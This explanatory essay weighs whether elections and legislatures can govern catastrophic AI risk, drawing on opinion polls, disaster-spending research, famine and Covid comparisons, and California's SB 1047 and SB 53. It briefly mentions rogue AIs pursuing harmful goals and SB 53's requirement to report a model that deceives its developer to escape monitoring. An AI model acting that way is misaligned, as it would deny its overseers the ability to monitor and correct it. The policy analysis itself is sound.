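# Whether democratic institutions can handle AI risk

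## What the dispute is about

Several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence have warned that such systems could one day kill people on a mass scale or slip out of human control. People who take the warning seriously disagree about who should act on it, including whether elections, legislatures and public debate can deal with the danger. On the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, the interviewer Anderson Cooper remarked to Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that nobody had voted on AI, and Amodei agreed. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*, dates the broadcast to November 2025, while Townhall's *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (2026), an opinion piece on a conservative American site, places the exchange in November 2026, when a clip of it spread online. Congress had at the time of the broadcast passed no law requiring commercial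 developers to test their models for safety, as CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* noted, so the companies largely policed themselves. Cooper and Amodei's agreement does not settle whether a vote, or the institutions that rest on votes, would have made anyone safer.

### Terms

A democratic process is any procedure by which citizens, or people answerable to them, make binding decisions. Elections, referendums and legislation qualify, as do the decisions of an agency acting under a statute. A panel of specialists therefore counts if a parliament created it and can abolish it, but not if it acts on its own authority.

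Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control, either through human misuse or through the system's own actions. *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023) uses the term "rogue AIs" for the second case, meaning powerful systems that carry out harmful goals whether or not any human intended the result. Researchers disagree about how serious the risk is. In 2023 Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed a declaration that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with them for work on deep learning, publicly disagreed. The dispute over democracy is mostly among people who accept that the danger is real enough to need governing. It usually concerns frontier AI, which covers the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the few companies that build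 them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Legitimacy is the right to make a decision that binds others, which is different from the ability to make a good one. Accountability is the ability of those affected to demand reasons from decision-makers and to remove or punish them. A judge with life tenure may have much legitimacy but little accountability. Investors can dismiss the head of a company, but the people whom a failed model would harm cannot.

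"Responsiveness" has two meanings in these arguments, and much confusion comes from mixing them up. It can mean public response, which is how strongly citizens and governments react to the dangers of AI as these become visible, or policy responsiveness, which is how closely law follows what citizens want. A country could have one without the other, since its parliament might faithfully reflect an indifferent public or fail to act when the public is alarmed. People who expect indifference will want to change public opinion, while those who expect deadlock will want to change institutions.

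### Grounds for doubt

Doubts about democratic processes begin with politicians' short time horizons. Members of the US House of Representatives face voters every two years, while protection against a catastrophe has to be paid for immediately and, if it works, the catastrophe never happens. A politician who funded it would have trouble proving it was worth the money.

Lawmakers also lack technical knowledge. The British magazine Prospect (2026) recalls the 2018 hearing in which Senator Orrin Hatch asked Mark Zuckerberg how Facebook could sustain a business if users paid nothing. It concludes that most legislators in Britain and America cannot weigh questions such as how to test a model for safety. Prospect counted one member of the House of Commons and four members of Congress who might be equipped to do so. It got those numbers by asking chatbots, so they deserve little weight, though the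 general complaint is hard to dismiss.

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules or regulators that should restrain it, and it is more likely when the industry holds the relevant knowledge. Strict rules can serve a company as well as weak ones can, though people usually fear that capture will produce weak ones. Rogelberg reports that when Anthropic announced it had thwarted a cyberattack carried out largely by AI, LeCun, then at Meta, accused those raising the alarm of seeking "regulatory capture". He meant that they were trying to frighten legislators into regulating freely available models out of existence.

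The most common complaint is that democratic institutions are too slow. Prospect observes that legislators are still working out whether to regulate social media at all, twenty years after Facebook opened to the public. According to *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026), Amodei has given the same reason for not yet letting representative governments help write the principles that guide Anthropic's models. He has also written that what he calls "powerful AI" could arrive as early as 2027.

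Competition between countries is a different kind of difficulty, because even a quick and well-informed legislature has limited reach beyond its borders. A country that restrains its own companies bears the burden alone and is still exposed to what others build. In a September 2026 interview summarised in Cumhuriyet's *Anthropic'in CEO'su Amodei'den yapay zekanın gelişim hızına yönelik itiraf*, Amodei called rivalry with countries such as China the hardest dilemma in taking action. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that President Trump has resisted a slowdown out of the same concern.

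### Grounds for reliance

Part of the case for democratic processes is consent, the idea that people whose lives are at stake have a claim to decide whether to run the risk. Lovely, a journalist critical of the industry, thinks this claim covers whether to build the technology at all, as well as the rules for its use.

Accountability is a separate reason, and it holds even for citizens who never consented to anything. Voters can dismiss a government that gambled with their safety. Townhall opposes putting innovation to a vote but grants that democracy lets people remove a power that fails them. For AI companies, it relies instead on the market to punish bad risks and on government to regulate the effects. Dismissal by voters and market losses both come after the event, which would be too late in a catastrophe, so the threat of them has to deter dangerous risks beforehand.

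Defenders also point to democracies' ability to correct errors. Opposition parties, courts and a free press have their own reasons to expose a government's mistakes, and a later majority can repeal a bad law. This advantage is greatest when a society can survive its mistakes. If a disaster would allow no second attempt, the ability to correct errors helps only as far as the society can learn from smaller failures beforehand.

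Finally, democratic institutions can draw on the knowledge of many kinds of people. Engineers know how a model works, but nurses, teachers and network administrators know what happens when people use it, and how much danger to accept for how much benefit is not an engineering question. The political scientist Robert Dahl made a similar point about nuclear arms in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). According to Prospect's summary of the book, Dahl rejected "guardianship", or rule by a small group of better-qualified people, because experts are not necessarily equipped for moral and political judgements and nothing guarantees that guardians will be disinterested. He conceded that citizens had never controlled nuclear weapons. In the 1920s, the journalist Walter Lippmann argued that the modern world was too complex for the public to play the part that democratic theory gave it. The philosopher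 John Dewey disagreed, because he thought that a good press could inform people well enough. This reason for relying on democratic institutions holds only if Dewey was at least partly right.

### Three claims that need separate arguments

Someone who doubts that democracies can deal with AI may be making any of three claims. The first is a forecast that democracies will fail to prevent a catastrophe. The second is a comparative claim that some other way of making decisions would do better. The third is a moral judgement that people would be justified in putting that alternative in place.

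The comparison does not follow from the forecast. Suppose, purely for illustration, that legislatures have a 60% chance of failing. A council of scientists or a company board might fail 40% of the time, or 80%, and nothing in the first figure settles which. Most of the grounds for doubt would in fact bear on the replacement as well:

- Competition with China presses on a company board at least as hard as on a parliament.
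- Elections are not the only thing that shortens horizons. Amodei has said that Anthropic is under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure", in a podcast that Rogelberg cites.
- Technical knowledge runs out for insiders too. Prospect quotes Amodei's admission of 2025 that AI developers do not understand how their own creations work.
- A company that governs itself has no need to capture a regulator, which hardly removes the worry behind the word.

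Of a legislature's defects, slowness is the one a small unelected body could most plausibly avoid, but speed helps only if the body decides well. Evidence that a legislature has failed therefore supports the forecast that democratic institutions will handle AI risk badly, while the claim that an unelected body would handle it better also needs evidence about that body.

The comparison also doesn't establish the moral judgement. Amodei himself made this distinction in November 2026, after the news site Axios reported a view inside Anthropic that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligence, i.e., AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes his reply that society should never "sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". According to Infobae's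 *Ceder la gobernanza a la IA es una mala idea* (2026), he likened the case for government by AI to the ancient case for autocracy, that it decides faster and more effectively, and said this would not justify autocracy even if it were true. Townhall uses the same distinction for nearly the opposite purpose. It argues that a vote can confer legitimacy without competence and that an economy needs competence, so nobody should have elected Amodei in the first place.

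Moving from the comparison to the moral judgement requires a further premise about how much consent weighs against survival. Someone who believes that any large cut in the chance of extinction outweighs consent will readily supply that premise, while Amodei's "never" rules it out. Many positions lie between these two. For example, an elected government might lend emergency powers to a technical body for a fixed period, and it would remain within the democratic process as long as it could take them back.

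### How common the doubt is

Pollsters have mostly asked whether people trust their country to regulate AI, which is a looser question than the forecast. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a large survey by Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, of 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025 and another 3,605 in the United States that March. Pew asked how much they trusted various countries and organisations, including their own country, "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". People could answer a lot, some, not too much, none at all or not sure. Across the 25 countries, a median of 55% had at least some trust in their own country and 32% had little or none.

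| Country | A lot of or some trust | Not too much or none | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 89% | 4% | 3% |
| Germany | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Australia | 65% | 32% | 3% |
| United Kingdom | 57% | 30% | 13% |
| France | 47% | 45% | 8% |
| United States | 44% | 47% | 9% |
| Italy | 37% | 48% | 15% |
| Greece | 22% | 73% | 5% |

Distrust was more common than trust in only five of the 25 countries: the United States, Italy, Greece, Argentina and Brazil. In the United States, nearly half expressed distrust.

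Pew asked about trust in the country rather than its government, and about the use of AI in general rather than catastrophe, so a respondent thinking of deepfakes or job applications would have counted the same as one worried about extinction. In the United States, a few months after a Republican president took office, 54% of Republicans and those leaning Republican trusted the country to regulate AI, compared with 36% on the Democratic side. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) report in *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* that supporters of the governing party were more trusting in most of the countries surveyed, and that in 19 countries so were people more excited than concerned about AI. Some of the doubt is therefore about whoever holds office, and an election could shift it without changing any institution.

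The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua reports a lower American figure, which it attributes to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026*. It says that 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed, compared with an average of 54%. This must come from a different poll, since Greece ranked well below the United States in Pew's data. The site does not give the survey question, and people may judge their "government" more harshly than their "country", so the 13-point gap is not evidence that trust fell between the two surveys.

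Between February and May 2026, Pew surveyed 13,696 adults in 12 other countries, most of them middle-income. Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in Pakistan and Bangladesh trust their own country to regulate AI, but no more than about 40% do in Peru, Colombia, the West Bank and East Jerusalem, and Chile. A median of 43% trusted China to regulate AI effectively, compared with 35% for the United States and 34% for the European Union. In the 25 countries surveyed in 2025, both democratic powers had ranked ahead of China, with the EU at 53%, the United States at 37% and China at 27%. Because the two surveys covered different countries, their results do not form a trend. In both years, Pew found that people who liked a power in general tended to trust it on AI.

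American polls from the autumn of 2026 come closer to comparing democratic institutions with the alternatives. The Los Angeles Times reported that in a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and few thought that either party had an advantage on the issue. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), reporting a mid-September survey of 2,051 adults, found that people tended not to expect AI companies to manage the technology responsibly by themselves and wanted companies and government to share the job. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans most trusted independent experts outside both government and the industry to regulate AI. Whether that preference is a rejection of democratic processes depends on who would appoint the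 experts and who could dismiss them.

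## Whether voters reward protection against disasters

Natural disasters are a useful test of the claim that democracies neglect dangers that have not yet struck, which political scientists call short-termism. Floods, storms and earthquakes happen often enough that researchers can compare what governments spent on them with how people then voted. Prevention costs money immediately, has no visible result when it works, and may bring its benefits only after the next election, when a different party is in office to take the credit. Relief payments reach victims soon after a disaster, and the victims know which government sent them. Politicians who expect voters to reward relief more than prevention will spend too little on prevention, even if they privately think it worthwhile.

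### Spending and votes in American counties

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) matched federal disaster spending in almost every American county with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It divided the spending into relief, such as compensation for lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control. Between 1985 and 2004, disasters caused an average of $16.5 billion in damage a year. The federal government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

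A simple comparison between counties would mislead, because a county on the Florida coast differs from one in the Nevada desert in much besides its disaster spending. Healy and Malhotra therefore used a regression that removes whatever is constant about a county and whatever moved the whole country in a given election. In simplified form:

vote share of the president's party = county effect + year effect + *a* × damage + *b* × relief + *c* × preparedness + *d* × previous vote share

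The model uses the logarithms of damage and spending, measured in dollars per person over the three years before the election, so a rise from $1 to $10 counts for far more than a rise from $101 to $110. The estimate for relief, *b*, was 0.454 and clearly different from zero. Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points there. The estimate for preparedness, *c*, was −0.136 with a standard error of 0.104, too close to zero to show an effect in either direction.

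Preparedness did reduce damage, however. In a separate regression, 1% more preparedness spending over two election cycles went with about 0.105% less damage in the next cycle. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so an extra $6.7 million of preparedness saved about $49.4 million, or $7.37 per dollar. Including savings in later cycles, after deductions for interest and for wear on the structures, raised the total to about $15 per dollar. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *2024 Climate Resiliency Report* (2024) gives $6 saved per dollar as the accepted figure for damage and cleanup, and $13 as its own estimate when wider economic costs are included. The Chamber is a business lobby, but its range is not far from the academic estimate.

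Healy and Malhotra estimated that about $27,000 of disaster relief bought one additional vote. At that average rate, an administration that spent $27 million on relief before an election would gain about 1,000 votes.

| | $27 million on relief | $27 million on preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| Votes gained | About 1,000 | None detectable |
| Damage avoided within one election cycle | None detectable | About $199 million |
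| Damage avoided in total | None detectable | About $405 million |

Disaster victims receive the relief money and may badly need it. But a president who wants votes has a reason to choose relief, even though the country would gain far more from preparedness. These estimates are averages, and the next levee built may protect less than existing ones. Even at half the estimated return, the preparedness money would avoid about $200 million of damage, but it would not win anyone an election.

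Healy and Malhotra called voters myopic, but their own tests did not support the usual explanation, which is based on electoral timing. Voters did not reward preparedness projects even when these started and finished within one presidential term, so the problem was not simply that a later administration gets the credit. Relief in the year before an election won about as many votes as relief over three years, so voters were not simply favouring whatever was recent. Larger projects did no better than smaller ones. The clearest difference was that relief won votes when it went directly to individuals, but not when it paid for shared goods such as clearing debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward protection that reached them personally. Electoral timing may therefore matter less than short-termism suggests, and protection's being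 a shared good may matter more. The data included no measure of media coverage, so voters' ignorance is another possible explanation.

A large disaster can make prevention popular for a while. Experts described the flood risk in California's Central Valley as a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005, but large-scale action followed only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. In 2006, 64% of Californian voters approved a bond issue that provided $4.1 billion for flood control. In New Orleans itself, 30% of residents in late 2006 put repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there named hurricane protection as their top concern, though the different questions exaggerate the fall. Something similar had happened in the city after Hurricane Betsy in 1965. The federal government expanded its work on the levees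 and was due to finish in 1978, but it still had not finished when Katrina struck.

### What people want when someone asks them

Election results show what voters rewarded, which may differ from what they wanted. In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 American citizens to divide $100 million between preparing for disasters and providing relief. The median respondent who was given no further information put 48% toward preparedness. Some respondents first read that more investment in preparedness could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. Those who had not read this gave preparedness an average of $44.4 million, and those who had gave $5.25 million more.

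In a second experiment, Bechtel and Mannino asked respondents about a local dam that would prevent $20 million of flood damage, and randomly set its price at $2 million, $8 million or $14 million. Most people were willing to build the dam, and the price had little effect on their support. On a scale from 10 to 100, average support was about 63 at the highest price and less than five points higher at the lowest.

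Experience of disaster made no measurable difference to how respondents divided the money or whether they supported the dam. This was true both of people who said they had suffered in a disaster and of people whose counties had recorded heavy damage or injuries. This is a reason to be cautious about hoping that an AI accident, or "warning shot", would by itself persuade the public to pay for prevention.

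Bechtel and Mannino thought their results might help explain why governments underprepare. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same 48%. The federal government had been spending about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness, so people who wanted a nearly even split were asking for much more prevention.

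In a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% said disaster prevention should have priority and 20% chose relief. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also chose prevention. Before the survey had mentioned the distinction, 30% of respondents brought up prevention in their own words and 33% brought up relief. A second survey in 2023, when Covid-19 was less on people's minds, again found a strong preference for prevention.

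Gilens and colleagues also described hypothetical governors running for re-election who had either raised disaster spending, with higher taxes and cuts to other programmes, or declined to. Raising spending on prevention gained a governor 3.3 times as much support as raising spending on relief. To check this against real votes, they found 11 state referendums between 1990 and 2022 that dealt only with disaster preparedness and that legislatures had put to voters in general elections. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all referendums put to voters this way. Eleven cases are too few to show that prevention is unusually popular, but they are some evidence against the idea that voters dislike it.

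Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), a university summary of this research, also claims that Americans act on these opinions by voting for candidates who put prevention first. The evidence doesn't establish this, because the referendums were about measures rather than candidates, and the governors were hypothetical.

Both sets of findings could be right. Survey respondents were told exactly what each governor had done, while real voters hear about relief on the news and may never hear about a reinforced dam. Gilens and colleagues suggest that this lack of information explains the missing reward. They cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief, which would give them little reason to publicise prevention. A referendum avoids this problem because the ballot paper tells voters what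 they are paying for. Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, a paper on Malawi, proposes another explanation, that voters value effective preparedness as much as effective relief but doubt that preparedness will work. Calacino and Martinez-Alvarez, in *Voters Can Reward Climate Adaptation Policy*, study a programme in Mexico City that helped households withstand water shortages. Unlike a distant levee, such a programme reaches people at home, as disaster relief does.

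There is therefore weak evidence that voters oppose prevention, but stronger evidence that they fail to reward it in real elections. That lack of reward may be enough to discourage politicians from funding it.

### Famine and the free press

The economist Amartya Sen argued that famines do not occur in functioning democracies with a free press, in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), written with Jean Drèze, and later in *Development as Freedom* (1999).

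Sen's explanation is that democracy gives rulers both a reason to prevent famine and the information they need to do it. Rulers seldom go hungry themselves, but they can lose elections and face criticism from opposition parties if they let people starve. A free press reports hunger in remote districts that officials might prefer to hide. Preventing a famine is also fairly easy once a government wants to do it. Sen estimated that famines rarely affect more than 5% to 10% of a population, and a government can usually protect those people by giving them enough income to buy food.

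India and China were Sen's main examples. The Bengal famine of 1943 killed two to three million people under British rule, but India has had no famine on that scale since independence in 1947. When drought struck the state of Maharashtra in 1973, the authorities gave temporary work to about five million people. China's famine of 1958 to 1961 killed perhaps 30 million. Local officials had exaggerated their harvests to please their superiors, and according to Sen the central government at one point believed it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it did. China had no free press to correct the figure or opposition party to exploit the failure.

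Sen and Drèze stressed that this protection did not extend to slower, less visible hunger. India's ordinary death rate was so much higher than China's that, by their estimate, deprivation caused more extra deaths in India every eight years than China's entire famine had. The deaths of undernourished children from common infections, spread over many years, did not make the front page, and no government fell because of them.

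Critics have also pointed to Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, where people starved under elected governments. Sen's defenders can reply that these were not fully functioning democracies, or that the deaths did not amount to a famine, but each such reply narrows what the theory predicts.

Sen's argument is more consistent with the American spending data than it first appears. The authorities in Maharashtra acted after the rains had failed but before large numbers of people died, and they did so by getting money to individuals. In Healy and Malhotra's terms, this was closer to relief than to preparedness. Democracies seem to respond well when a danger has become visible and there is still time to stop it.

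### Covid-19 in democracies and autocracies

Democracies and autocracies faced the Covid-19 pandemic at nearly the same time, and early comparisons favoured autocracies. Yusuke Narita and Ayumi Sudo concluded in *Curse of Democracy* (2021) that democracy had caused more Covid-19 deaths in 2020. By late 2022, China, with 1.4 billion people, had reported just over 5,000 deaths on the mainland, while the United States had reported more than a million.

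Reported deaths depend on how many people a country tests and how honestly it counts, so many researchers prefer excess deaths, the number of deaths from any cause above what would be expected in a normal year. The World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths worldwide in 2020 and 2021, compared with 5.4 million reported deaths from Covid-19. Its estimate for Russia was about 1.1 million, more than three times the official toll. For India, a democracy, it was 4.7 million, roughly ten times the official toll, and the Indian government rejected it. Both poor registration of deaths and deliberate concealment can distort official tolls.

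China's Covid record looks worse when it includes the deaths after lockdowns ended. The lockdowns kept deaths very low for almost three years, but the government abandoned them in December 2022, and the virus spread while many old people had not had enough vaccine doses. The authorities reported about 60,000 hospital deaths over the first five weeks, while several outside estimates for the whole wave exceeded one million. Secrecy had also done harm at the start of the pandemic. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about the new disease. Sen blamed this kind of suppression for China's famine.

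Death rates during the COVID-19 pandemic varied widely among democracies. New Zealand had fewer deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021, while Peru had one of the highest rates of excess death in the world. The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators looked for the causes of such differences across 177 countries in *Pandemic Preparedness and COVID-19* (2022). Countries where people trusted the government, and especially where they trusted one another, had fewer infections. How democratic a country was did not predict its results nearly as well. Pandemic preparedness scores did not help much to predict results either, and the United States had ranked first in the best-known preparedness index in 2019.

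The researchers calculated that the world might have had 40% fewer infections if every country had at least matched Denmark's level of trust between people, and 13% fewer if every country had at least matched its level of trust in government. Both figures depend on the assumption that trust caused the difference, which a comparison between countries cannot establish. People in autocracies may also hesitate to tell pollsters that they distrust their rulers. Still, the pandemic offers little support for suspending democratic government for the sake of safety.

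### What carries over to AI

Protection against an AI catastrophe is a purely shared good. No household would receive a cheque, and no voter could identify the disaster that a safety test had prevented. Voters reward politicians least for this kind of protection, according to the American spending data. The survey evidence is more encouraging, since it suggests that people will support prevention when someone explains it to them. However, Bechtel and Mannino raised support by giving a figure for how much damage preparedness could have avoided, and nobody can calculate an equivalent figure for a catastrophe that has never happened. Hartmann's proposed explanation, that people doubt whether protection works, would also apply more strongly to AI than to a flood wall.

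In the survey questions, taxes and cuts to other programmes paid for prevention. Restraining frontier AI could also delay useful products and reduce revenue, and the companies that lost money would have a strong reason to resist.

Sen's mechanism would apply to AI only if the danger had visible victims, the government knew how to apply a remedy, and enough time passed between the first deaths and the worst of them. An AI danger that grew over months through increasingly serious accidents might meet those conditions. A danger that followed suddenly from the release of a single system would be as hard to see beforehand as chronic hunger, and would then kill faster than a famine. Reporters would also find AI dangers harder to investigate than famines, because they can walk into a starving village but cannot inspect a company's unreleased model. A law that forced companies to disclose dangerous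 test results would provide some of the early warning that newspapers provided in India.

The finding about trust probably matters less for AI risk. Slowing a virus required millions of people to stay at home or accept a vaccine, whereas stopping a dangerous AI system from being built depends mainly on a few companies and the governments that can compel them. Trust would matter again if someone used AI to start an epidemic.

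Since an AI catastrophe may allow no second attempt, voters or legislators would have to act on a forecast. They have sometimes done so. After a comet struck Jupiter in 1994, Congress pressed NASA to look for objects that might hit the Earth, and in 1998 the agency set out to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide within ten years. It reached that goal slightly late. In 2005 Congress extended the search to much smaller asteroids with a deadline of 2020, which NASA missed by a wide margin. But looking for asteroids was cheap, and no industry stood to lose money by it.

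## American state laws on frontier AI and the attempts to override them

A law on frontier AI imposes costs on companies that can afford to fight it. Congress has not passed such a law, so the American record comes mostly from the states, especially California, where most of the companies have their headquarters. California's legislature has passed frontier AI bills in three rounds since 2024.

### SB 1047

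Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, at a cost of more than $100 million. It was meant to prevent "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

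Before training a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, build a way to shut it down completely and write a safety protocol. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, the developer would have had to check whether it could cause critical harm. The bill forbade release if an "unreasonable risk" remained. Afterwards, the developer would have had to undergo yearly independent audits and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

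The bill let companies decide the details of safe practice but required them to take "reasonable care", a standard from negligence law. A court would have considered, among other things, how a company's protocol compared with those of its rivals. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, appointed by the governor and the legislature, would have had to approve yearly changes to the computing threshold.

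The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action supported SB 1047, and their joint statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), called the veto a setback for responsible AI development worldwide. Elon Musk also backed the bill. An analysis for legislators, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), opened with a letter in which current and former employees of frontier companies listed human extinction among the risks. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* lists the Chamber of Commerce among the organisations that urged a veto. Anthropic asked for amendments, received many of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

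The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Overriding the veto would have required two-thirds of each house, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The bill had passed the Senate with enough votes for an override, but was six votes short of that in the Assembly.

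In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and accepted that the state might have to act alone. He objected that a threshold based on cost and computing power would miss smaller models that might be just as dangerous, and so give the public "a false sense of security". He also thought that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that it was not based on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing. His objection to the threshold is reasonable, but it is an argument for covering more models, and the veto left all of them uncovered. Newsom also mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. We cannot tell from his message how much this influenced him, though the Los Angeles Times highlighted the industry's opposition to the bill in its headline,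 *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to propose a framework. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace led the group. In its June 2025 report, the group stressed transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. Wiener built his second bill, SB 53, on these recommendations.

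SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and then to follow it. With each new model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. The company writes its own rules and the state can fine it for breaking them, but the law does not set a required level of safety. The company may change its rules if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

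The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the bill's supporters and opponents and quotes their letters. The supporters included Anthropic, labour unions, the University of California, and many groups concerned with AI safety or children. Anthropic argued that the bill would make voluntary practices mandatory, and that without it competition might tempt companies to cut back their safety work. Anthropic also stood to benefit, since a law requiring what it already did would cost it little. But LeCun's charge of regulatory capture does not fit SB 53 well, because the bill exempts developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less from its heaviest duties.

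The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it further. They wanted the law to apply based on how dangerous a model was, not how large the company was, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small developer could build a powerful model. They also objected to a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations.

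By then, according to the committee's analysis, legislators had dropped the independent audits planned from 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns. The last amendments were dated 5 September 2025, and the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. The Senate gave its final approval on 13 September by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, a year to the day after his veto. He described it as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

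### The two bills compared

The table compares the final text of SB 1047 with SB 53, the law California adopted. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, reproduces SB 53 in its entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with the main duties only for those above $500 million in revenue |
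| Harm to prevent | Mass casualties, or $500 million of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident |
| Safety plan | Write one before training; it must meet the duty of reasonable care | Publish one and follow it; no required level of safety |
| Dangerous model | No release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | No ban; publish a summary of the risk assessment |
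| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No such duty |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None; the company must describe its use of outside assessors |
| Use inside the company | The same tests and ban apply as for release | Send the state confidential summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Incidents | Report within 72 hours, including events that only raise the risk of harm | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent; most categories require actual harm |
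| Maximum fine | 10% of the computing cost of training, then 30% for repeat violations, where a violation causes harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on the risk of serious incidents |
| Cloud companies | Identify customers who buy enough computing power to train a covered model | No such duty |
| Updating the definitions | A state agency, with the board's approval | The legislature, on a department's advice |

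The highest fine for a first violation would have fallen from $10 million to $1 million for a model that cost $100 million in computing power, and from $100 million to $1 million for a model that cost $1 billion. SB 1047 would also have let the state's attorney general seek damages and court orders.

The change to incident reporting may matter more than the fines. Suppose someone steals a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, but no one has yet been hurt. SB 1047 would have required a report if the theft demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. SB 53 requires one only if the theft results in death or injury. It also requires a report, even if no one is hurt, when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Otherwise, California will mostly learn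 of thefts and escapes only after they have hurt people, which limits the law's value as an early warning.

The process arguably corrected the first bill, SB 1047. In 2024 courts had no settled practice for judging what a careful AI developer would do, and published frameworks help create one. The expert group drew a comparison with tobacco companies, which had hidden their own research on cancer. SB 53 makes that kind of concealment harder. In its letter, Anthropic contrasted these disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

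But few of the changes address Newsom's stated reasons for his veto. He had complained that SB 1047 covered only the largest models. SB 53 kept the same computing threshold and added a revenue threshold, although the expert group had cautioned against judging developers by their size. He had also complained that SB 1047 ignored how companies used their systems, and SB 53 does not distinguish high-risk uses either. The experts had emphasised independent evaluation, yet legislators removed the audits. The turn toward disclosure can reasonably count as a correction, but the late cuts of 2025 followed industry's objections more closely than the experts' advice.

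### Auditors return in 2026

Newsom signed two more bills a year later, on 9 September 2026. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets criteria under which the state can designate organisations to verify AI systems independently. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, requires the state to create a register of AI auditors and, from January 2029, bars unregistered people from auditing compliance with state law. In CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, Bauer-Kahan says industry cannot be left to "grade its own homework".

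The headline of that report overstates the laws. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that they regulate who may audit but do not require any company to get an audit. Auditors must keep their records for at least ten years, may not review their own earlier work, and may not send anyone who was responsible for the matter under audit at the same company within the past 12 months. Companies do have one incentive to hire an auditor, since an audit may reduce their liability for harm.

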